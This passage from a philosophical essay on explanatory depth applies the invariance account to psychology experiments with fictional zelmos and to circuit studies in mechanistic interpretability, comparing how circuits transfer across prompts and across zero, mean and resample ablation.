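In the first, 182 people played scientists on a fictional planet. In one story, they were studying whether eating yona plants gives lizard-like animals called zelmos sore antennas. They saw that in one experiment, eating the plants raised the proportion of animals with sore antennas by about 40 percentage points. A second experiment had a similar average result, but half of its 400 animals had drunk salty water and half fresh water. In the stable condition, the effect was about 40 points in both groups. In the unstable condition, it was more than 80 points with salty water and almost zero with fresh water.

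Participants then rated claims such as "For zelmos, eating yonas causes their antennas to become sore" from 1 to 7. They agreed less when the relationship was unstable, although its average strength was the same. Stability accounted for about 48% of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain. It made no detectable difference whether the claim was worded as a cause or an explanation, or whether it was about one animal or the whole species.

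The second experiment, with 393 participants, tested whether people were just counting the animals to which the claim applied. The helpful condition, such as salty water, now occurred in 30%, 50% or 70% of the population. People still preferred stable relationships, and the size of the preference did not detectably depend on the percentage. Keeping the average strength equal required making the unstable effect weaker within its group as the group got larger. This could have hidden an influence of frequency, but the researchers report that a further study ruled that out.

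The third experiment used a more realistic story. The 201 participants read that bone density was twice as high in people who took folate, a B vitamin, as in people who took a placebo. In the stable version, bone density doubled in people with either of two equally common gene variants. In the unstable version, only people with one of the variants benefited. Participants who read the stable version agreed more that folate increases bone density, by 0.51 standard deviations. They were also more willing to consider taking it themselves, by 0.42 standard deviations, even though they didn't know which variant they had. They were not significantly more interested in a free brochure or a clinical trial.

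### What these ratings can justify

These results support the descriptive claim that people value stability, but they don't help us rank overlapping ranges. In all three experiments, the stable relationship held in both circumstances and the unstable one held in only one, so the stable one would already rank higher by containment. Vasilyeva and colleagues also varied only the number of circumstances in which a relationship held, and they leave to future research the question of how the importance of those circumstances affects people's judgments.

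Even if people agreed on which circumstances are important, they could be wrong. The post on invariance on The Brains Blog separates the question of how people judge causes from the question of how they ought to judge them, and the usefulness of stable relationships in new situations helps answer the question of how they ought to. The zelmo example shows why usefulness is a better justification than a survey. Suppose we know only the average effect of 40 points and we visit an island where all the water is fresh. Our prediction will be right if the relationship is stable, but wrong by about 40 points if it is unstable. We would make a similar mistake on an island where all the water is salty.

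For G1 and G2, though, the number of mistakes depends on whether we expect low or high values of $x$. So this justification works for the pairs in the experiments, but other pairs still need a weighting.

The folate result is harder to interpret. Vasilyeva and colleagues argue that the expected utility of taking folate was the same in both versions, so people seem to value stability for more than its practical benefits. But judging by the figures, people with variant A had about three times the bone density of the placebo group. The choice was between a certain doubling and an even chance of tripling or no change. These options are equally good only if the gain from tripling is worth twice the gain from doubling. Someone who mainly wants to avoid fragile bones could reasonably prefer the certain benefit.

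People's preferences also seem to change with their purposes. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, ran six studies with 2,364 participants in total. People generally liked simpler causal models, but they cared about the information that simplifying loses. When they had a particular decision to make, they were more willing to lose information that was irrelevant to it. This fits Kinney's view of what people do, but it doesn't show that explanatory depth itself depends on decisions, because people might be choosing the most convenient model.

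### The proportionality objection

Marcellesi argues against weighing interventions by importance as well as against counting them. He considers two generalizations that explain why a sample of water in a freezer is frozen rather than liquid. The interventions under which the first is invariant are no more important than those under which the second is invariant, and some are less important. Yet the first seems to give the deeper explanation, because it cites a cause that is proportional to the effect, meaning that the cause is described in the right amount of detail.

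Stephen Yablo's standard example of proportionality is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, "it was red" is a better explanation than "it was scarlet", which wrongly implies that the pigeon would not have pecked at another shade of red. Similarly, "the temperature was below zero" seems a better explanation of why water froze than "the temperature was −17.3°C".

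We might reply that the variety of the interventions matters, not their importance. Marcellesi answers that the less proportional generalization in his example also covers a wider variety of what-if questions. He concludes that the range account is inadequate, especially since Woodward himself treats proportionality as a norm for causal explanations.

The natural reply is that proportionality is a separate virtue. Blanchard and colleagues take this approach to a very similar case, an explanation that cites the exact temperature of −17.3°C together with a generalization relating every temperature to the state of the water. The explanation has too much detail, but they don't think this makes the generalization less stable. We can then say that the generalization's range is as wide as before and that the explanation is worse because it lacks proportionality.

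The extra detail also does not change which what-if questions we can answer about freezing. According to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward's later definition makes a model of the pigeon with the values "red" and "not red" exactly as proportional as one that also separates scarlet from other reds. We can use either model to make the pigeon peck. The first model is simpler, which is a good reason to prefer it but not a reason to think it has a wider range.

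However, if proportionality is separate from depth, a deeper explanation can be worse overall. That conflicts with Hitchcock and Woodward's use of "depth" and "goodness" as synonyms, which Marcellesi points out, and it means we need some way to weigh depth against proportionality. The two may not be fully separate either. Blanchard and colleagues describe breadth as tightly connected to proportionality, and Kinney and Lombrozo measure losses of both stability and proportionality as losses of information. Kinney and Lombrozo's participants showed no sign of treating the two kinds of loss differently.

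The freezer example also doesn't show that a more proportional cause always makes for a deeper explanation. Kinney (2019) argues that this is not generally true when causes only change the probability of their effects. So the objection shows that a good explanation depends on more than the importance of interventions, but it leaves open whether we can use importance to rank explanations by the width of their ranges.

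### The lack of an agreed list for neural networks

Even if we accept Woodward's remedy, it works only in fields that have privileged changes, but researchers who study circuits have no agreed list of them. A few changes are uncontroversial. If an account of how GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object worked for "Mary" but failed for "Alice", most people would think something was wrong with it. It is much less clear whether the account must also hold when both names are repeated, or when we replace the activity of other heads with zeros instead of averages.

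Existing research on circuits can't yet settle which interventions matter more. Physicists learned that fundamental laws hold under changes of place by finding many laws that do. To learn something similar about circuits, researchers would need to test many accounts under the same changes and see which changes the successful ones hold under. They have usually chosen prompts and ablations to suit the behaviour they were studying, so if an account fails under some new change, the account could be shallow or the test could be unreasonable.

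Which interventions matter most can depend on what an explanation is for. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing explanations of AI models by how much they could improve performance on a specified decision task. Its measures include the most that anyone could gain from an explanation and how much of that gain people could not already get without it. But this requires specifying a task, and people study circuits for different reasons. Someone who wants to predict a model's mistakes on customers' messages will care most about new prompts, while someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing heads will care most about interventions inside the network.

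## How far circuit accounts carry over to other prompts

The proper-subset test would be enough to compare circuits' ranges of prompts if, for any two circuits found for the same behaviour, one worked on every prompt where the other did. Nobody would then have to decide which prompts matter more. Several studies since 2024 provide evidence on whether circuits are like this.

### The indirect object circuit with more repeated names

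Wang and colleagues tried GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat both names, but they didn't measure how well their circuit reproduces the model on those prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their DoubleIO prompts add a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" to the middle of the usual prompt about Mary and John, and their TripleIO prompts add a second sentence about Mary. The right answer is still "Mary" in both cases.

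According to the original account of the circuit, the model avoids the repeated name. This doesn't explain how it could pick the right name when both names are repeated. On these prompts, GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time, and the circuit did even better than the full model.

| Prompts | Model's lead | Original circuit's lead | Faithfulness | New circuit's lead | Faithfulness |
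|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The leads are average differences in logits. Faithfulness here is the circuit's lead divided by the model's, so the ideal score is 1.

The original circuit outperforms the model because the test ablates connections outside the circuit. The circuit includes the connections that carry information about the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but not the ones that carry information about the second "Mary". It therefore suppresses only "John", while the whole model also detects that "Mary" is repeated and becomes less confident in its answer. The scores of 1.29 and 2.59 show that the circuit is unfaithful to the model, even though the circuit's answers are right.

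Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt. Both new circuits contained the same 26 heads as the original and all 110 of its connections. The DoubleIO circuit added 10 connections from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit added another 10 from the third. They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. Its components do carry over, but the original circuit does not reproduce the model's behavior on the new prompts without the added connections.

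Each new circuit's range probably includes the original circuit's range. The tables give no scores for the new circuits on the original prompts, but the added connections start from words that those prompts don't contain, so the new circuits should behave just like the original on them. The TripleIO circuit would then match the original circuit on the original prompts and come much closer to the model on TripleIO prompts. The evidence is weaker for DoubleIO, because 0.77 is almost as far from 1 as 1.29 is.

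The comparison has since become easier to repeat. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that pairs the original task with a two-sentence version and checks whether a circuit found on one still works on the other without a new search. The toolkit scores this separately from stability, which is the similarity between circuits found on different random samples of the same task.

### Different components and sampling noise

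Many studies test whether researchers find the same components after changing the data. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two circuits of equal size share half of their connections, the index is about 0.33.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports such figures for GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The three tasks were indirect object identification, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. The researchers repeated the search on 100 resampled copies of each dataset, in which some prompts occur several times and others are missing. The average Jaccard index between circuits from different copies was 0.56. It was 0.79 for newly generated datasets of the same kind and 0.80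 for paraphrased prompts.

Resampling the prompts changed the circuits more than rewording the prompts did. Resampling also produced worse circuits, whose answers differed from the model's on 44% of inputs, compared with 15% after paraphrasing. One likely reason is that a resampled dataset contains fewer distinct prompts. The researchers tentatively suggest that a circuit should average at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable.

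Rai and colleagues found an overlap index of only 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same dataset, so a modest overlap between circuits from two kinds of prompt may be due to chance differences between the samples. Two random circuits of the same size, each with 5% of the model's connections, would score 0.026.

However, chance does not explain all of the variation. In GPT-2 small, the exact causal importance of a connection often varied from prompt to prompt by about half of its average value. Researchers normally use faster methods that estimate importance from gradients, and these added further noise. More data would reduce sampling noise, but several different circuits might still pass the same tests. Rai and colleagues cite a finding by Chen and others that circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

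Even circuits with a real difference in components may be equally faithful. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits that Rai and colleagues found for adding two numbers and for adding three had an index of just 0.36. Yet both had faithfulness scores of 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. The reverse happened with the indirect object circuits. The original shares 92% of the DoubleIO circuit's connections but gives a much larger lead on the DoubleIO prompts.

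Overlap also depends on the size of the parts we count. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, across six tasks and five models. They listed the parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. This list covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers' other main components), but only 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons.

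The recurring heads and blocks were not specific to the task, either. On average, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Circuits for different tasks had an average index of 0.56, while two search methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an index of 0.23. So two accounts can share most of their components without explaining the same behaviour. Conversely, according to Rai and colleagues, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) found that models that handle both pictures and text use largely separate circuits for the two, though with fairly similar functions.

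The claim that a circuit carries out a behaviour holds on a set of prompts if the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on those prompts. Finding different components in a new search on other prompts doesn't show whether the old circuit still works on them. To find where the claim stops holding, we have to run the old circuit on the new prompts and check whether its faithfulness changes by more than sampling noise would explain.

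### What a stability certificate guarantees

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) remove unstable components. They run an ordinary circuit search 1,000 times, and for each run they delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that share. They make no decision about the remaining components and leave them out of the circuit.

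The certificate guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that none of the certified decisions would change if somebody made up to $r$ edits to the dataset. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With their usual settings for images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers one edit. If $p$ is 0.99 it covers 59, which is the largest number they report, but each run then sees only about 1% of the examples.

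This guarantee covers one source of sampling noise. It doesn't cover a different prompt distribution, which would replace every example in a dataset that may contain hundreds. It also concerns which components the procedure selects, so a circuit could keep the same components under every permitted edit and still reproduce the model's behavior poorly.

Anani and colleagues also tested their circuits on prompts that differed from those used in the search. On indirect object prompts, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 49% of GPT-2 small's connections, while the ordinary method needed 80% of them to reach 99%. On a harder version of the task, accuracy was 91% for the certified circuit, 85% for the ordinary circuit and 79% for the whole model.

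But a circuit that is much more accurate than the model isn't faithful to it. The clearest example is ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often misclassify. The whole network classified 7% of the pictures correctly, and the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. Each circuit belongs to one class and is tested on pictures of that class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%.

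They also report the best score over all circuit sizes for each test. On the familiar indirect object prompts, the best certified circuit had 13% of the connections, not 49%, so the results on the two sets of prompts come from different circuits.

Anani and colleagues point to another kind of certificate, from Hadad, Katz and Bassan, which guarantees that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. This comes closer to what the range account requires, but so far it works only for small image classifiers.

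### Testing each circuit on the other's prompts

To test whether one range contains the other, we need to find a circuit on each of two prompt distributions, A and B, and score both circuits on new prompts from both distributions. If the distributions overlap, the prompts they share should have a separate column in the results table.

| | Prompts only in A | Prompts in both | Prompts only in B |
|---|---|---|---|
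| Circuit found on A | own prompts | shared prompts | other's prompts |
| Circuit found on B | other's prompts | shared prompts | own prompts |

In a table for G1, which holds from 0 to 4, and G2, which holds from 3 to 8, the columns would be the values below 3, from 3 to 4, and above 4. G1 fails above 4 and G2 fails below 3, so neither range contains the other. If G2 had also held below 3, its range would have contained G1's, at least on the values in the table.

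The table also needs a check for sampling noise. We can repeat the search on several samples from A and see how much the scores vary. The DoubleIO results illustrate why a score well above 1 should count as a failure.

Little of the existing evidence has this form. Nainani and colleagues tested the original circuit on the new prompts, but their tables don't cover the reverse test. Anani and colleagues tested circuits from the familiar data on the shifted data. Li and Subramani tested circuits in both directions, but between different tasks, and they removed the circuit instead of running it alone. Removing a circuit shows whether a task depends on its parts but not whether those parts are sufficient.

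Rai and colleagues come closest. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: identifying the indirect object, naming the object in a given box, adding numbers and continuing a repeated sequence. The two variants in a pair differ in one respect, such as whether a sentence is active or passive. For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of the model's connections, and tested it on 200 other prompts. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and left out tasks that a model did badly. The two variants in a pair share no prompts, so the middle column is missing.

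One pair replaces the names in the indirect object task with letters, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person", where the right answer is "Y". These are the scores for GPT-2 small:

| Circuit found on | Tested on names | Tested on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Rai and colleagues compare each circuit with the one found on the prompts being tested. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit from variant $i$ on prompts of variant $j$, the shortfall is

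$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

The name circuit falls short by 27 points on letters, and the letter circuit falls short by 13 points on names (a point is 0.01 of faithfulness). Both shortfalls exceed the noise floor, which was 4 points for names and letters, so the transfer fails in both directions. The noise floor is the difference between two scores that only 5% of pairs exceeded when each set of test prompts was resampled in pairs 2,000 times.

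They did this for 136 pairs, counting the same two variants separately for each model:

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Fails both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In 86 of the pairs, or 63%, one circuit worked on both sets of prompts and the other worked only on its own, as nested ranges would produce. In only seven pairs, about 5%, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. But these percentages depend heavily on which variants the researchers wrote. The boxes task accounts for 101 of the pairs, largely because its lists come in seven lengths and its question can ask about any of eight positions. In the indirect object task, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts in 4 of the 21 pairs, or 19%.

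Overlap between circuits predicted these results poorly. The median Jaccard index was lower for pairs that failed both ways (0.45), but it was almost the same for pairs that worked one way (0.55) as for pairs that worked both ways (0.54).

### Why seven pairs may be too few

Two circuits look nested when the first works on every tested prompt where the second works. Testing more prompts could still show that they aren't nested, because there may be a prompt where only the second works. But once each circuit has failed on a prompt where the other works, no further testing can make the pair nested.

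In one example from the published scores for Llama-3.1-8B, the prompts list eight objects in eight boxes, and the model must name the first, third or last object.

| Circuit found on | First object | Third object | Last object |
|---|---|---|---|
| First object | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Third object | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Last object | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Across prompts about the first, third and last objects, neither the first-object circuit's range nor the third-object circuit's contains the other. The first-object circuit seems to have the wider range if we look only at prompts about the first and third objects, because it scores nearly as well as the third-object circuit on prompts about the third, while the third-object circuit does badly on prompts about the first. But on prompts about the last object, the third-object circuit scores 0.85 and the first-object circuit only 0.52.

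The count also depends on how we treat scores above 1, because Rai and colleagues count only shortfalls as failures. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit from lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, which they class as a successful transfer. If we judge circuits by their distance from 1, transfer between lists of two and lists of eight fails in both directions. So does transfer between lists of two and lists of five or seven, even if we require a difference of 22 points, which is more than any noise floor in their analysis.

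The same change removes one of the original seven pairs. On prompts about the third object, Qwen's last-object circuit scored 0.96 and its third-object circuit 1.08. Rai and colleagues count the difference as a 12-point shortfall for the last-object circuit, but that circuit's score is closer to the model's own.

Some of the remaining failures could be due to chance. The noise floor accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the 600 prompts used to find each circuit, and changing those prompts can change the circuit considerably. When Qwen's last-object circuit was tested on the fourth object, it fell short by 5.9 points, only slightly more than the noise floor of 5.3. A new search with different prompts might well reverse that result.

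The failures between names and letters are harder to dismiss because they occurred in both directions in all three models. Rai and colleagues also repeated the GPT-2 small search with a slower method that ablates each connection directly instead of estimating its importance from gradients. The name circuit then scored 0.94 on names and 0.62 on letters, and the letter circuit scored 0.65 on names and 0.90 on letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, a cruder gradient method found a letter circuit that scored 0.61 on names, almost the same as the name circuit's 0.62. The name circuit scored only 0.34 on letters, against the letter circuit's 0.65, so by that method the pair looks nested.

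## Whether different types of intervention test the same claim

Most of the tests so far changed the prompts and kept the type of ablation fixed, but studies that find different circuits often differ in both. Suppose one circuit reproduces a model's behaviour when we replace everything outside it with zeros, and another does so only when we replace everything outside it with averages. The two tests might cover different parts of one range, as low and high values of $x$ do for G1 and G2. We could then compare the circuits by weighting those parts, if we could justify the weights. But the circuits might instead explain different things, as Galileo's law and Boyle's law do, and then no weighting could establish which is deeper.

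### What each type of intervention tells us

A head's activity on a prompt is a list of numbers, $a$. We can split it into its average over a set of comparison prompts and its departure from that average:

$$a = \bar{a} + d$$

Mean ablation keeps the head's mean activity, $\bar{a}$, and removes $d$, the prompt's departure from that mean. Resample ablation copies the head's activity from a single comparison prompt, so it keeps $\bar{a}$ and replaces $d$ with the comparison prompt's departure. Zero ablation removes both $\bar{a}$ and $d$. In the indirect object task, $\bar{a}$ can carry the fact that a name should come next, and $d$ can carry which name occurred twice.

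| Intervention | What-if question: how would the model have answered if these parts had... |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | contributed nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | carried only what the comparison prompts have in common? |
| Resample ablation | behaved as they do on one particular other prompt? |
| Interchange intervention | held the value that some variable has on another prompt? |

Averaging and resampling can give very different results. Miller and colleagues studied a model that names an athlete's sport from three options. When they replaced all of the model's activity with averages, which removed the evidence about the athlete, it was right about a third of the time, as if guessing. When they resampled, it was never right, because the replacement activity always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport and so also supplied evidence for a wrong answer.

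An interchange intervention may copy activity in the same way as resampling, but it tests a more specific prediction. In the swaps between sums described earlier, for example, the answer should change to a particular new number. In causal scrubbing, a related method, the prediction is that the output will not change. If a part only detects whether the input is even, replacing its activity on one even input with its activity on any other even input should leave the output the same.

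What we ablate also affects which claim we test. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later part receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what just one of them receives. Ablating nodes therefore tests whether certain components are enough for the task, and ablating edges tests whether they are enough when they communicate only through certain connections.

### How the score of one circuit moved

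Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% for the indirect object circuit by ablating whole heads with averages and specifying the word positions at which each head in the circuit matters. In 2024, Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied these choices. The score was substantially higher when they ablated edges instead of nodes. It was lower when they ignored word positions. It was also lower when they resampled instead of averaging, though for edges this difference was not statistically significant.

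Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name, and others gave scores above 100%. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with both edges and word positions specified, had a median score well over 100%.

Smaller choices also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven comparison sentences per template, and the score kept rising as Miller and colleagues used more. The order of averaging mattered too. Suppose that on two prompts the correct name leads by 4 and 1 in the model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. The average lead is 2.5 in both, so the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to a score of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, but averaging percentages gave substantially higher scores.

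These differences matter because there is no single correct procedure. Miller and colleagues think researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, but they argue that other choices often have no clearly correct answer. The seven earlier studies they reviewed all used different procedures. They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology", so a different procedure might have led to a different circuit and a different algorithm.

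Miller and colleagues support this with a tiny model compiled from a known program. It reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The model uses one edge only for the positions of the characters. Positions are the same for every string, so the circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys them, but not under resampling, which leaves them intact. An earlier study had taken the circuit with the edge as the right answer and found that three search methods, all based on resampling, failed to recover it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and took the circuit without the edge as the right answer instead. All three methods then recovered it perfectly.

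In this example, though, the range account can still rank the two circuits. The larger circuit also passes under resampling, because keeping an edge whose useful content never changes does no harm. The smaller circuit passes only under resampling. The larger circuit's range therefore contains the smaller one's, which makes the larger circuit the deeper explanation.

For the indirect object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if researchers want the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, and mean ablation if they take that mechanism for granted. The circuit found with mean ablation explains why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John", while the one found with zero ablation also explains why it answers with a name at all. We can compare the two as explanations of the choice between names, but the mean-ablation circuit isn't worse for leaving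 out why the model answers with a name, since it was never meant to explain that.

### Two readings of the watering case

The plant equation has a similar problem, since it fails when all the water arrives on the last day of the season. Hitchcock and Woodward offer two readings of such failures. Sometimes the odd method isn't a proper intervention, as with the high-pressure hose. In other cases it is, but the variable is too coarse, and we should replace the total $X_1$ with the amounts for each week:

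$$Y = b_1W_1 + b_2W_2 + \cdots + b_nW_n + a_2X_2 + U$$

If the last coefficient, $b_n$, is close to zero, the new equation correctly implies that flooding the pot on the last day won't help. (A realistic version would also need to include the effects of long dry spells.)

Both readings can apply to zero ablation. On the hose reading, zeros damage later parts of the network for reasons unrelated to losing information about names. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes measuring how much of an ablation's effect any equally large change at the same place would produce, which is one way to check for this damage.

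On the other reading, "the head is ablated" is a coarse variable like total water, and $\bar{a}$ and $d$ are like the weekly amounts. An account that separately describes what depends on $\bar{a}$ and what depends on $d$ can predict the results of both zero and mean ablation, so the two ablations test different parts of its range. We can write such an account for the compiled model. I think this reading is better wherever we can write one, because the account then predicts a result that would otherwise count as a failed test.

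The choice between the two readings may matter little for a single equation, but it can matter a great deal when we rank two explanations. Suppose one circuit passes under mean ablation and fails under zero ablation, and another does the reverse. If both tests count, neither circuit's range contains the other's. If we exclude zero ablation as an improper intervention, the first circuit has the wider range. If we then readmit it as a change in background conditions, the two circuits are unranked again.

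Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, give a case where two types of intervention clearly test the same claim. Part A of a network feeds part B, and the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarise their activity, with normal values $a_0$ and $b_0$. An account of the network gives an output for every pair $(a, b)$. If we change A and let B respond, $b$ follows a line, $b = ma + c$. If we change A and hold B still, $b$ stays at $b_0$. Now take two accounts whose outputs differ by

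$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

When B responds, the second bracket is zero and the accounts agree. When we hold B still, they differ by $m(a-a_0)^2$, ignoring the sign. Two accounts that differ by $(a-a_0)(b-b_0)$ instead agree when we hold B still and differ when B responds. So unless $m$ is zero, each experiment can expose an error that the other misses, although both test the same function of $a$ and $b$.

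Kadu and colleagues also checked whether a measurement from one setting holds in another in the indirect object circuit. They changed a head that steers and measured the effect of a head that copies the name. In the median run, that effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat this result as exploratory, but it suggests that different types of test sometimes agree.

### Later evidence on rankings

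Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the usual scores favour the better of two circuits. They took published circuits for four tasks and made rivals of the same size by exchanging some components for others outside the circuit. They scored each circuit by how close its output probabilities were to the full model's, under each type of ablation. Then they measured on new prompts how often it gave the model's answer (or, for dates, a valid answer), always under resampling. A pair is misranked when the score favours the circuit that does worse on the new prompts. These are the percentages of misranked pairs among the rivals:

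| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Later year | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

For later years, zero ablation ranked circuits worse than chance. When it ranked the wrong circuit higher, that circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than the other. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, even the resampling score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

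Geng and colleagues regard all of these as failures of the scores. But they measure performance on the new prompts by resampling, so we would expect some disagreement with zero ablation if the two test different claims. A circuit that relies on constant activity from its surroundings will do well under resampling and badly under zero ablation, and both results may be correct. The misrankings in the resampling column are harder to explain this way, because those scores also come from resampling.

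Geng and colleagues attribute misrankings to the replaced activity, which changes the inputs to the parts that remain. To test this, they restored some of the model's original activity outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on new prompts too. This shows that the replaced activity can determine which circuit looks better, but because they could try up to 50 restorations for each pair, it doesn't show how often that happens.

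The choice between nodes and edges can matter even more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five models copy sequences of common and rare tokens. They first kept only the edges that their searches selected at every level of token frequency. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the same components instead raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues found the opposite for the indirect object circuit, where keeping only the circuit's edges gave higher scores. A node-level test is therefore not always easier to pass than an edge-level test, because the extra edges can carry signals that hurt performance as well as signals that help.

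Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether edges found at only one level of frequency help most at that level. Under resampling, these edges did, by about two or three percentage points. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation, so the researchers attribute it to resampling. The evidence for this seems weak. Under zero ablation, the three largest models performed close to chance, which left little room for an advantage. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in these models was larger than under resampling, at about five to seven points, but too uncertain to rely on.

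Removing a behaviour and recovering it are also different tests. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) changed a model's preference between two answers by varying how often two symbols occurred in a prompt. They measured how much of this change disappeared when they replaced some heads' activity with zeros, and how much they could recreate by giving those heads average activity from prompts with the other count. For one ordering of the symbols, a set of 12 heads chosen for removal alone scored 0.70 on removal and 0.65 on recovery. A set of the same size chosen for both scored lower on removal (0.66) but higher on recovery (0.76). Either test alone can mislead, because removing heads may disrupt the model more generally, and replacing their activity may change an answer that other heads could have produced anyway.

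Some findings hold across different types of ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find GPT-2 small's backup heads, which take over when the main heads are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 whether the ablation used zeros, averages, resampling or random noise. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

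### When many accounts pass the same test

Passing one type of test may not settle which account is right, even if we agree the test is fair. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answers without the rest of the network and, for each of these, an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates.

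The researchers then used interchange interventions to test two algorithms that the network might be following. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match one of them to neurons. When the researchers trained other networks of various sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

If we count only whether a circuit works alone on the possible inputs, the 85 circuits have identical ranges and are therefore equally deep, even though many of their interpretations are incompatible. This is a reason to include several types of intervention in the range, since a second type might distinguish accounts that the first can't. Doing so doesn't completely solve the problem, because interchange interventions also failed to rule out many accounts. The problem may be less severe in networks that do more, as the number of accounts fell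 when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on up to four functions at once. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each helps us predict and control the network.

### States that a network never reaches in use

Many interventions create activity that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even copying some of the numbers from one activity pattern into another can do this. Suppose the normal patterns for one type of input fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a point about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found unusual activity with three popular methods.

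Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens and, according to Méloux and colleagues, also replied that an explanation found in this way can still be useful for prediction and control. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) includes a different defence, for mean ablation, which is that unusual activity should harm performance much more often than it helps, so the ablation is unlikely to be the reason a circuit still performs well.

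Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the worry by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which of their 1.4 million interventions relied on them. On a pronoun task, they optimised interventions to produce the expected answer. When the planted pathways involved visibly unusual activity in single neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through those pathways. The defence of mean ablation therefore seems reasonable for replacements that researchers fix in advance, but not for interventions they optimise to succeed.

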